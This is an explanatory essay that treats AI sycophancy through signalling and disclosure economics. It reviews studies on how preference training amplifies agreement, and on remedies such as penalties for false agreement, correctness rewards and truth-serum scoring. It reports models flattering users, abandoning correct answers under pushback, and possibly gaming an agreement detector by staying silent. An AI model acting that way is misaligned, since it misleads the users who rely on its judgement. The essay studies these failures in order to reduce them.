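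People can also give an AI's disagreement too much weight. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments Tomaino ran with Jung in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino thinks this is because people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in arguing with a machine that won't change its own. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for their original view, so those who didn't argue were easier to persuade.

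The AI in these experiments had instructions to disagree, so only its arguments could justify a change of mind. The AI's persuasive advantage shrank when participants learned that it could be persuaded, and disappeared when they got a message they couldn't answer. By the same reasoning, users might argue more with an assistant known for backing down and be less persuaded by it, even when its first objection was right.

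Tomaino's account also makes it harder to interpret Hall and Hart's finding that people wrote longer, more detailed replies to the challenging chatbot. They may have been thinking harder about their relationship, or building a better defence of what they already believed.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher could ask the user what the assistant objected to and how often she thinks it objects to sound plans. If she can't describe the objection, she missed it. If she can, the researcher could compare her estimate with the assistant's measured rate. A user who thinks the assistant objects to half of all sound plans, when it objects to one in twenty, is reasonable to discount its objections given her belief, but the belief is false, and she needs to see the assistant's record.

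## What would make disagreement costly to fake

A user who has no record of her assistant's past objections could still trust an objection that would have been much harder to make if her plan were sound. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a cost can separate true claims from false ones in this way, using the example of an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant will be.

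### Why a cost is not enough

Some applicants in Spence's example produce 1 and others produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't change what anyone produces, but it is harder for the less productive applicants. Counting time and effort as well as money, y units cost them y and cost the more productive applicants y/2.

Suppose y* is 1.5. A less productive applicant would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, so he doesn't get it. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with the education and 1 without it, so she gets it. The employer's rule is therefore right, as it would be for any y* between 1 and 2.

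If education level y cost both kinds of applicant y, both would reach y* when it was below 1 and neither would when it was above 1. The employer would therefore learn nothing, however expensive the education was. For the signal to be informative, it must satisfy what economists call *single crossing*, which means that each extra unit of the signal must cost the better type less, relative to what that type gains.

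Signals can also be wasteful. Zeng points out that the more productive applicants end up with at most 1.5 when they have to prove themselves through education. If nobody got an education, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is above 1.5 when more than half of applicants are the more productive kind. By analogy, a user has little reason to demand proof of every objection from an assistant whose objections are nearly always right.

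### When an assistant would risk an objection

Suppose an assistant loses c in approval whenever it disagrees. With probability v, someone later checks who was right, and the assistant then gains R if its objection was correct and loses R if it was mistaken. If it believes with probability p that the user is wrong, its expected gain from objecting is

vpR − v(1 − p)R − c

This is positive only if

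p > 1/2 + c/(2vR)

With c = 1, v = 0.25 and R = 10, the assistant objects only when it is more than 70% sure. If v is zero, it never objects, because objecting would lose approval and gain nothing.

An assistant loses the same approval whether its objection is right or wrong, so the loss alone is not evidence that the objection is right. The later check makes the objection informative, because an assistant expects to gain from the check only if it has good grounds for objecting.

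The table shows what the user could learn if she is wrong half the time. It assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An assistant with threshold t then objects to a fraction 1 − t² of wrong claims and (1 − t)² of right ones.

| Chance of a check (v) | Confidence needed to object | Wrong claims it objects to | Right claims it objects to | Ratio of disagreement | Ratio of agreement |
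|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 20% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 16% | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 51% | 9% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 83% | 31% | 3% | 11 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 or less | Never objects | 0% | 0% | – | 1 |

As checks become rarer, the assistant objects less often and each objection becomes stronger evidence. The popular idea that a yes-man's "no" is strong evidence depends on this kind of threshold for objecting, which random flattery doesn't provide. But the assistant's approval also becomes weaker evidence, and once v falls to 0.1 the user gets no objections.

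In this simple model, the assistant risks nothing by agreeing. If a check also rewarded correct agreement and penalised mistaken agreement by R, the threshold would fall to 1/2 + c/(4vR), or 60% with the original numbers. Scoring agreement would thus lower the threshold as much as checking objections twice as often.

The cost can also be negative, for example if people admire an assistant that stands up to them. With c = −1, the threshold is 30%, so the assistant objects to many claims it thinks are probably right. If there are also no checks, it objects to everything.

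Users may rarely be able to check the objections that matter most, because nobody finds out whether an abandoned plan would have worked. An objection about courier prices is easier to check, since the user can get quotes whether or not she launches.

### Length, tone and displayed effort

An assistant can use a stern tone as easily when a plan is sound as when it is flawed. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that phrasing affects how well a correction changes people's beliefs, but an assistant can phrase a false objection the same way.

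A long chain of reasoning does cost something. Suppose the interface reports that the assistant thought for four minutes and used 40 cents of computing power before objecting. If it could build a case against a sound plan with the same time and money, the expense wouldn't help the user tell whether her plan is flawed, just as education wouldn't reveal an applicant's ability if it cost every applicant the same. The user also has to spend time reading the result.

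Reasoning passes Spence's test when it is harder to produce for a false objection than for a true one. If the courier's published prices leave a profit, an assistant will struggle to derive a loss from them, because it needs a wrong number or a faulty step. It could write two thousand words on the mood of office workers without that difficulty, even if its objection were false.

Effort could still be informative for a particular assistant. If its developer found that it reasoned for four minutes before 40% of its correct objections and 10% of its mistaken ones, a four-minute objection would deserve more weight. The evidence would be the measured difference between the two rates, and the user couldn't assume that another model would show the same difference.

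### Who bears the cost

An assistant can object without anyone in the conversation losing anything. The model normally receives no reward or penalty for that reply, so neither c nor R applies.

The assistant may have faced both during training. Raters who prefer agreement impose something like c, and questions with known answers allow something like R. Training could teach the model to object only above a certain confidence, and this habit could persist after the rewards stop. The user would then have reason to trust an objection even though the assistant no longer faces a penalty for making it.

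How far she can rely on it depends on what the developer was able to check. Suppose training included many arithmetic problems with answer keys and many business plans that raters judged by impression. Then v would be high for arithmetic and close to zero for business judgement, where the assistant might learn to agree, or carry over a habit from arithmetic that doesn't suit business. These are inferences from the model, and only testing each subject separately could confirm them.

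Developers bear a more lasting cost if users leave for a more agreeable assistant, and most of the experiments suggest that people like agreement. Spence remarks that signalling costs take the place of reputation for job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build one. A developer is always in the market, so it could build a reputation. That would work only if users could tell which objections were right. If they notice only that the assistant was unpleasant, the developer loses as much from a correct objection as from a mistaken one.

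A warranty would make the developer's stake visible. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers products whose quality is too costly to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see. A seller can guarantee such a product against breakdowns, which costs less if the product is good.

Suppose a developer promised to pay $50 for every objection that an independent accountant found to be mistaken. If 10% of an assistant's objections were mistaken, each objection would cost the developer $5 on average. If 60% were mistaken, each objection would cost $30. A developer that valued an objection at $10 could afford the promise only for the assistant with the 10% error rate.

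Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. This assumption fits an objection about courier prices reasonably well, but not a warning that the lunch business will fail, because that outcome also depends on how well the user runs the business.

### Burning money

Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, seem to contradict Spence. They let the sender in the Crawford–Sobel model publicly destroy money as well as send free messages. Destroying a given amount costs every sender the same, yet it can reveal the truth completely. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their main theorem but confirmed this conclusion.

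In the earlier rating example, the assistant knows that a plan is worth ω and wants the user to rate it b higher than that. It can reveal ω by burning 2bω. With b = 0.12, it burns 0.096 for a plan worth 0.40 and 0.192 for one worth 0.80, in the same units as its loss. To claim that the plan worth 0.40 is worth 0.41, it would have to burn another 0.0024, slightly more than it would gain from the higher rating. Larger exaggerations would leave it even worse off.

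This works because the assistant still cares about accuracy, so a high rating is worth more to it when the plan is good, while burning money costs it the same either way. An assistant that wanted only approval would gain the same from a high rating whether or not the plan was good, so burning money could at best make it indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

In this equilibrium, the assistant burns no money to report the worst plan, and burns more the better the plan is. Kartik's corrected theorem also allows an equilibrium in which a single free message covers all plans worth less than 0.26 and the assistant burns money to identify each better one. In both cases, an assistant that leans towards flattery can criticise for free and be believed, but must burn money for its praise to be believed.

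Burning money is expensive for the sender, though. The assistant's average loss would be 0.134 if it revealed every plan this way, 0.098 if it babbled and 0.050 if it used the two free messages from the earlier example. It would therefore rather babble than burn money to reveal every plan. Senders in the laboratory experiments of *Money talks?* (2015) also preferred free messages. Free messages tended to break down only as the two sides' interests moved further apart, and senders with high values then started burning money.

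Kartik also shows that if the sender can burn only a tiny sum, every equilibrium is close to one of ordinary cheap talk. Except in knife-edge cases, the option to burn money doesn't make free messages informative where they weren't before.

### A tiny difference in cost

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, are more optimistic about small costs, if those costs differ between senders. In their model, members of two groups meet, and one can reassure the other before each chooses peace or conflict. Every sender wants the other side to choose peace, so if messages are free, they all send whichever one works best, and it conveys nothing. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that even an arbitrarily small cost makes messages somewhat informative again if reassurance costs slightly less for senders who have had peaceful encounters.

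Their proof has a gap. When the costs are small, it requires the receiver to sometimes choose peace with a sender who is certain to choose conflict, which is against the receiver's interests. But the idea does work in a simpler setting.

Suppose an assistant gains 1 point whenever the user acts on its objection. It loses 0.01 points for objecting to a sound plan and nothing for objecting to a flawed one. The user thinks 20% of plans are flawed and will act on an objection only if she is at least 50% sure the plan is flawed. If she acted on every objection, the assistant would object to every plan, so an objection would leave her estimate at 20%, which is too low for her to act.

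In equilibrium, the assistant objects to all flawed plans and a quarter of sound ones, so an objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the user's estimate that the plan is flawed to 50%. She acts on 1% of objections, so the assistant's expected gain from a false objection equals its cost of 0.01.

So a difference of 0.01 is enough for objections to influence what she does, which free objections couldn't do. But it doesn't help her, because at 50% she is indifferent between acting and not acting, and so does no better than if she had ignored the assistant. She benefits only when a false objection costs at least 1, which is what the assistant gains from being believed.

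### Evidence that the user can check

Some objections are close to impossible to make about a sound plan. Suppose the user has a spreadsheet that calculates the profit on each delivery. The assistant could support its objection in several ways:

- It could give a failing test, such as an order of three lunches for which the spreadsheet shows a profit and a calculation by hand shows a loss.
- It could quote the line in the courier's price list that sets a minimum charge she left out.
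- If she claims that every delivery within two miles makes money, it could give a counterexample, such as a single lunch sold for $9.50 with a $6 courier charge and $5 of food.

She can check each of these herself, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant objects to everything or is only following her instruction to attack the plan.

Each item proves something fairly narrow. The test shows that the spreadsheet and the hand calculation give different results, but she still has to decide which is right. The quotation may come from last year's price list. The counterexample refutes a claim about every delivery, but most deliveries could still make money. An assistant can also attach a true but minor fact to a sweeping conclusion, so she should check whether the evidence supports the whole objection or only part of it.

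### When silence is revealing

Evidence can also make an assistant's silence informative. Grossman imagines a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well state the number.

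Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this *unravelling*. In the lunch plan example, an assistant that wants to please the user and knows her profit per lunch would mention the profit if it were good. If the assistant calls the plan promising but doesn't mention profit, she should suspect a loss.

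Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Similarly, if a flattering assistant lists three strengths and the weakest is an attractive logo, the user should conclude that anything it left out is no more favourable than the logo.

These inferences need strong assumptions. Unlike Milgrom's buyer, the user usually can't verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and she may not know whether the assistant looked up courier prices at all. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) explains, economists showed in the 1980s that unravelling can fail in this situation, because a sender with bad evidence can pass for one with none.

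*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) gives a formula that shows how quickly the inference weakens. A forecaster sometimes learns that a peer agrees with her but never learns that he disagrees. If the peer's signal is right with probability q and she hears of an agreement with probability α, the likelihood ratio of silence, as evidence that she is wrong, is

[1 − (1 − q)α] ÷ (1 − qα)

With q = 0.9 and α = 1, the ratio is 9, so silence is as strong evidence against the plan as open disagreement. The ratio falls to 4.8 at α = 0.9 and 1.7 at α = 0.5. For the lunch plan, α is the chance that an assistant whose signal favours the plan would have worked out the profit and mentioned it. The user can raise α by asking for the figure. If the assistant could easily calculate it but still talks about something else, that is much stronger evidence against the plan than its silence was before she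 asked.

Disclosure can also be too burdensome. Suppose plans are worth anything from 0 to 1, the assistant wants the highest rating it can get, and the effort of proving a plan's worth cancels out 0.1 of that rating. The user rates unproven plans at 0.1, their average worth. The assistant therefore won't prove a plan worth less than 0.2, because it would be left with less than 0.1. Silence then means that the plan is in the bottom fifth. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this kind of cutoff to work from the early 1980s.

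*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a cost prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and proving its value costs the assistant 0.1. The assistant would prove the value of any plan except the worst, so the user could infer from its silence that the plan was worth 0. A missing calculation should therefore worry the user more than a missing survey of 200 offices, since the assistant could do the calculation with almost no effort.

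It also matters how easily the user can check what the assistant says. Grossman limits this part of his analysis to statements that buyers can check easily. A doctor could explain his research on ulcers, but a patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. He could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to understand but very hard to verify. An assistant's 40-page financial model may be no more use to the lunch seller than the doctor's research is to his patient. If she can't check it, its figures could be invented, and it is no better as evidence than any other long reply.

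Occasional checks would deter a seller who feared being caught, but the possibility of a check doesn't change a deployed model's replies. Users can learn from spot checks how often the model's evidence is sound, but if a decision depends on one particular figure, they have to check that figure.

People may also infer too little from silence. In the disclosure experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of non-disclosure unless they got repeated feedback. In an earlier version (2015), receivers drew better conclusions when they saw how often senders disclosed each quality score. The equivalent for an assistant would be to tell users how often it states the profit for plans that make money and for plans that lose money.

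## How training rewards agreement and how it could reward accurate disagreement

Developers decide which replies to reward in training, and that choice affects how often an assistant objects to wrong claims and to right ones.

### How training reweights a model's replies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what preference training does to agreement. People first compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a *reward model*, which scores replies so that the scores match people's choices. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the original model. If this training reached its ideal end point, the result would be

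P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. In this formula, training never creates new replies. It makes well-rewarded replies more common at the expense of the others.

Suppose the user says that $9.50 covers her costs, which is false. The original model has only two replies. It agrees 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. If the reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher and β is 2, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72:

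P(agree after training) = 0.3 × 2.72 ÷ (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

If β is 4, the model agrees 76% of the time.

With many possible replies, the general result is

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) ÷ average of e^(β × reward)

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's replies. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36 and the average is 1.52, which gives the rise of 24 points. Agreement with false claims grows if and only if the right-hand side, averaged over those claims, is positive.

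The covariance includes the factor 0.3 × 0.7, so training has little effect on a model that was already nearly certain. If the original model agreed with the false claim 1% of the time, the same reward would raise that rate to only 2.7%.

### Where the reward gets its bias

In the usual reward model, the gap between two replies' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer the first, so a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeable reply only 62% of the time. Even the 6% effect that Sharma and colleagues estimated could matter. If it means that raters choose the agreeable reply 56% of the time, the gap is 0.24, which raises the model's agreement from 30% to 41% when β = 2.

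Light training increases agreement if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues show that this depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, which can favor corrections even when most votes favor agreement. Suppose raters prefer four out of five agreeing replies to a correction 70% of the time, but prefer the fifth only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies win 56% of the comparisons, but their average reward is 0.24 lower than that of the corrections.

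Very light training would therefore make the model agree slightly less. But at β = 1, its agreement would rise from 30% to 44%, because training would by then have nearly eliminated the terrible agreeing replies, and the passable ones would be displacing the corrections. The average reward is only a rough guide to the effect of strong training.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. A developer could test this by giving the same replies to independent raters.

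The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 used some feedback of this kind. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of standard tests and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

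### How often rewards favour agreement

To find out how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which a user had added a suggestion or a challenge. For each question, they generated 64 replies after telling the model to support the user and 64 after telling it to be accurate. They scored the replies with three public reward models.

The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, with similar shares for all three reward models. The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training should reduce sycophancy there.

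They checked this by having a model write several replies to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen replies agreed more on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it.

The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain because the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to reward agreement. The prompts also vary in kind, and in one the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

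### Sycophancy before preference training

In the formula, training can only amplify agreement that the original model already shows, so some of that agreement must come from outside this training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Some were *base models*, which have learned only to continue text. Others had been through *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, and some had also been through preference training.

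Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly, so they could separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far a claim moved it. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's answer 10%. Its answer leads by ln 8, or 2.1, in log-odds, so a claim that shifts the log-odds by 2.5 toward the user's answer changes the model's choice. If later training raises the model's probability for its own answer to 98% and lowers the user's to 0.5%, the lead becomes 5.3, and the same claim no longer changes the choice. The model looks less sycophantic, but it gives the user's claim just as much weight, and its wrong answers are harder to correct.

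Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim had more influence than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family and question set. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the same source had more influence on both the base model and its released version.

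Models mostly began giving up answers in conversation after the base-model stage. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be measured abandoned at most 20% of their right answers at nearly every level of firmness. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

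This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most at that stage, and preference training then reduced the habit. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. So preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, and sometimes reduces it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which the "original model" is whatever the developer has when preference training begins, and the reward can favour either giving in or holding firm.

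When the user named a wrong answer in her reply, models trained beyond the base stage switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers at every stage after the base model, so a user could not infer from its concession how confident it had been. The released Qwen2.5 model gave up nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones.

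Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reached different conclusions about the origin of sycophancy partly because some tested models by putting a claim in the question and others by pushing back in conversation. Their own main results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter. Larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

### Penalising agreement with false claims

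A good remedy would make the assistant object more often when the user is wrong, but not when she is right. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, δ, from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. They look for the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing such agreement.

Let p be the original model's rate of agreement with a false claim, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of e^(β × reward) over its agreeing and correcting replies. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by e^(−βδ), so

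P(agree after training) = p e^(−βδ) M₁ ÷ [p e^(−βδ) M₁ + (1 − p) M₀]

This equals p when e^(−βδ) M₁ = M₀, which gives

δ = (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀)

If the result is negative, training was already reducing agreement and no penalty is needed. In the two-reply example, δ is 0.5, which cancels the reward for agreeing. In the example with the terrible replies, δ is 0.63 at β = 1, even though the agreeing replies had the lower average reward.

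The penalty changes how likely the assistant is to agree rather than correct, but not the relative probabilities of the responses within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from increasing, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. The assistant should therefore keep most of what else it learned.

However, the penalty does not restore accuracy. The model in the example goes back to agreeing with the false claim 30% of the time. If supervised fine-tuning had already trained it to give in, it would keep that behavior too.

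The penalty also requires the developer to know which claims are false. The table compares the penalty with alternatives, assuming that the original model objects to 70% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, that β is 2, and that the reward favours agreement by 0.5 whether the claim is right or wrong. In the last row, the developer replaces this reward with 0.5 for a correct verdict.

| Training | Wrong claims it objects to | Right claims it objects to | Ratio of disagreement | Ratio of agreement |
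|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 10% | 7 | 3 |
| Preference training | 46% | 4% | 12 | 1.8 |
| With a penalty of 0.5 on false claims | 70% | 4% | 18 | 3.2 |
| With a penalty of 0.5 on all claims | 70% | 10% | 7 | 3 |
| With a penalty of 1 on all claims | 86% | 23% | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 86% | 4% | 22 | 7.1 |

Preference training makes objections stronger evidence here, because it suppresses 61% of the mistaken objections but only 34% of the correct ones. The user pays for this with weaker approval and more missed errors. (This assumes that the original model hesitates equally over all wrong claims, and equally over all right ones.)

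Compared with ordinary preference training, penalizing an assistant for agreeing with false claims makes correct objections more frequent without changing the frequency of mistaken ones. Applying the same penalty to agreement with any claim, true or false, makes both more frequent, and doubling that penalty causes the over-correction described earlier.

The row for false claims is optimistic because the formula treats each claim separately. A real model has to apply what it learned to new, unlabelled claims, and it can tell false claims from true ones only as well as its knowledge allows. If it can't judge whether offices would pay $12, penalties for agreeing with mistaken users may make it less willing to agree with anyone.

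Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Any such penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement. An assistant might learn to avoid detection by helping with the user's marketing and saying nothing about her price.

### Rewarding verified answers

A developer with an answer key can reward correct verdicts directly. In the last row of the table, a model trained this way objects to 86% of wrong claims, up from 70% for the original model, and to 4% of right ones, down from 10%. No other row shows an improvement in both rates.

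The result depends on the training data including both users who are right and users who are wrong. If nearly all users in the data are wrong, training rewards contradicting everyone, and if nearly all are right, it rewards agreeing with everyone. When users are right half the time, always agreeing and always contradicting each score 50%, while following a signal that is right 90% of the time scores 90%.

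Balanced data teaches the assistant to ignore the user's opinion, even though real users may be right more than half the time. The user can then combine the assistant's signal with her own opinion without counting that opinion twice.

The balance between users who are right and users who are wrong also has to hold within each kind of user. If users who mention ten years in catering are right more often in the training data than other users, the model can learn to defer to anyone who mentions experience. Some users also need to offer real evidence, as in Ma and colleagues' joint training, because an assistant should still respond to reasons.

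### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model without an answer key by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method Dražen Prelec devised for surveys in 2004. It rewards people for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

In this version, the group consists of 64 replies from the same model to the same question. Each contains an answer and a prediction of how often the others will give each answer. Its score has two parts:

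information score = ln(actual share giving this answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

prediction score = sum over answers of actual share × ln(this reply's predicted share ÷ actual share)

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Training then makes replies with above-average scores more likely.

Suppose a user says that a price of $9.50 covers the costs, then asks an assistant whether it does, and the assistant generates ten replies. In seven, its reasoning concludes that the price doesn't cover the costs, but in one of these it answers "yes" anyway to please her. In the other three, it concludes that the price does cover them. The assistant expects half of the ten answers to be "no" when it has concluded "no", and 30% to be "no" when it has concluded "yes".

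| Replies | Conclusion | Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | No | +0.34 | −0.02 | +0.32 |
| 1 | No | Yes | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | −0.32 | −0.19 | −0.52 |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 43%, but 60% of the replies are "no", so that answer is surprisingly common. The reply that copied the user would have scored 0.41 if it had given its own conclusion. Its prediction was as good as those of the honest replies, so copying lowered its total only through the information score.

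Copying the user's view can score higher than answering honestly on a particular question. Mytsyk and colleagues give an example in which the group expects replies to split evenly. If 90% of replies support the user's view, copying it gets an information score of 0.59, while honest answers average 0.37. If only 10% support it, copying scores −1.61 and honest answers still average 0.37. When the two cases are equally common, copying averages −0.51. They prove that, with large enough groups and under their assumptions about the model's beliefs, copying always scores lower than honesty on average.

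If every reply in a group copies the user's mistake, the scores can't correct it. In one training group, the user claimed to be from Erdenet and said that it was the capital of Mongolia. The three replies that Mytsyk and colleagues print all reasoned that Ulaanbaatar was the capital, then answered that Ulaanbaatar was not. Two predicted that 95% of people would get the question right, and one predicted 50%. Scored as a group of three, the first two would get −0.77 each and the other +1.54. Training would favour the reply that predicted 50% for its better prediction, although its answer was just as sycophantic.

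### What the truth serum achieved

Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on 100 others. Adding a user's statement changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the statement present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell from 97% to 95%.

They compared this with several methods that use an answer key. Synthetic-data training teaches the model to give the correct answer whether or not the user gives an opinion. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the attention heads most responsible for sycophancy. SMART is Beigi and colleagues' reasoning method. The correctness reward uses the same training procedure as the truth serum but rewards right answers.

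| Method | Answers changed by the user, after training | Accuracy with the user's statement | Accuracy without it | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 4% | +13 points | −2 points | 9.4 |
| Correctness reward | 5% | +17 points | 0 | 6.9 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 points | +1 point | 0.1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 points | +2 points | 0.1 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | −1 point | 1.1 (second stage only) |

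With 100 test questions and one training run per method, the differences among the first four are too small to rank them. The difference in computing power is much clearer. The truth serum used about 80 times as much as synthetic-data training, mainly because it generates 64 replies to each question. The correctness reward also used a lot of computing power for the same reason. A developer that already has an answer key therefore has little reason to use the truth serum.

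The test shows that the model resisted mistaken users, but not that it would agree with correct ones. The user is wrong in every example that Mytsyk and colleagues give from this question set. If that holds for the whole set, a model that contradicted every user would also do well on the test. This problem affects all five methods in the table, including those that train on correct answers.

It is also unclear why the truth serum worked. A reward based only on the prediction score, which ignores the model's own answer, cut the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the training prompt may have helped, since it told the model that surprisingly common answers would be rewarded. On the same test, the full reward did not improve results for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On a separate test with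 repeated pushback, all five models they trained held their positions for longer on average, though only three of the gains were statistically significant.

### Training without an answer key

The truth serum rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. The earlier assistant flatters at random in 60% of its replies. If training removed all of that flattery, its approval would be stronger evidence, but its objections would be no stronger than before. It would also object to 10% of right claims instead of 4%, because its signal is sometimes wrong and flattery would no longer hide those errors.

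On a subject where the assistant's signal is no more accurate than a coin toss, the same training would make it object to half of all claims, whether or not they were true. If it wrongly believed that offices never pay $12 for lunch, it would tell every user so, and the truth serum would give it no reason to reconsider.

The other remedies also require an answer key. Without one, a developer can't restrict the agreement penalty to false claims or balance cases where the user is right with cases where the user is wrong. The developer could still show the assistant each plan twice, once from a user who likes it and once from a user who doesn't, and reward the assistant for giving the same verdict both times. This would discourage flattery, but an assistant that called every plan flawed would also earn the reward.

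For some parts of a business plan, the developer can work out the right answer itself. It could take a lunch plan whose deliveries make money, raise the courier charge until they lose money, and have users present both versions with praise. Training could then reward the assistant for objecting only to the altered plan. The developer would have more trouble checking whether offices would pay $12 for lunch, because it would need records from businesses that tried charging that price.

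## Interfaces that make disagreement easier to judge

A developer can also change the software around the model without changing the model itself. The software could withhold the user's opinion from the model, show the user a second model's judgment beside the first, or show how often the first model's past objections turned out to be right.

### Hiding the user's opinion

An assistant can't echo a user's opinion if it doesn't know what that opinion is. The earlier assistant flatters in 60% of its replies and otherwise reports a signal that is right 90% of the time. If the user asks for its verdict without giving hers and compares the two afterwards, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 1.5, and the average reply carries four times as much information. Withholding her opinion would also prevent an assistant from habitually contradicting her, but not from finding fault with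 every plan.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of a message affects sycophancy. They took 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions, including "I believe that..." and "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two grader models scored each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored higher, especially when the user sounded certain.

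They then tried several remedies on the assertions. The table converts their estimates into the relative odds that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy, where 1 means no improvement.

| Remedy | Relative odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|
| The model changes "I believe" to "the user believes", then answers | 0.79 |
| The model is told not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| The model turns the assertion into a question, then answers | 0.38 |
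| A separate model writes the question, and the answering model sees only that | 0.19 |

Only the last remedy hid the opinion, and it worked best. But some of the improvement was bound to happen, because a grader will find little excessive agreement in a reply to someone who hasn't expressed a view. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became more accurate.

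Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, provide some evidence on accuracy. They gave models questions that contained a false assumption. When a model failed to point it out, they asked it directly whether the assumption was true, and models correctly called it false in 51% to 75% of these cases. So a user who has been asking how to advertise her profitable $9.50 lunches might learn more by asking whether $9.50 covers the costs. (Every assumption in the test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have looked well informed.)

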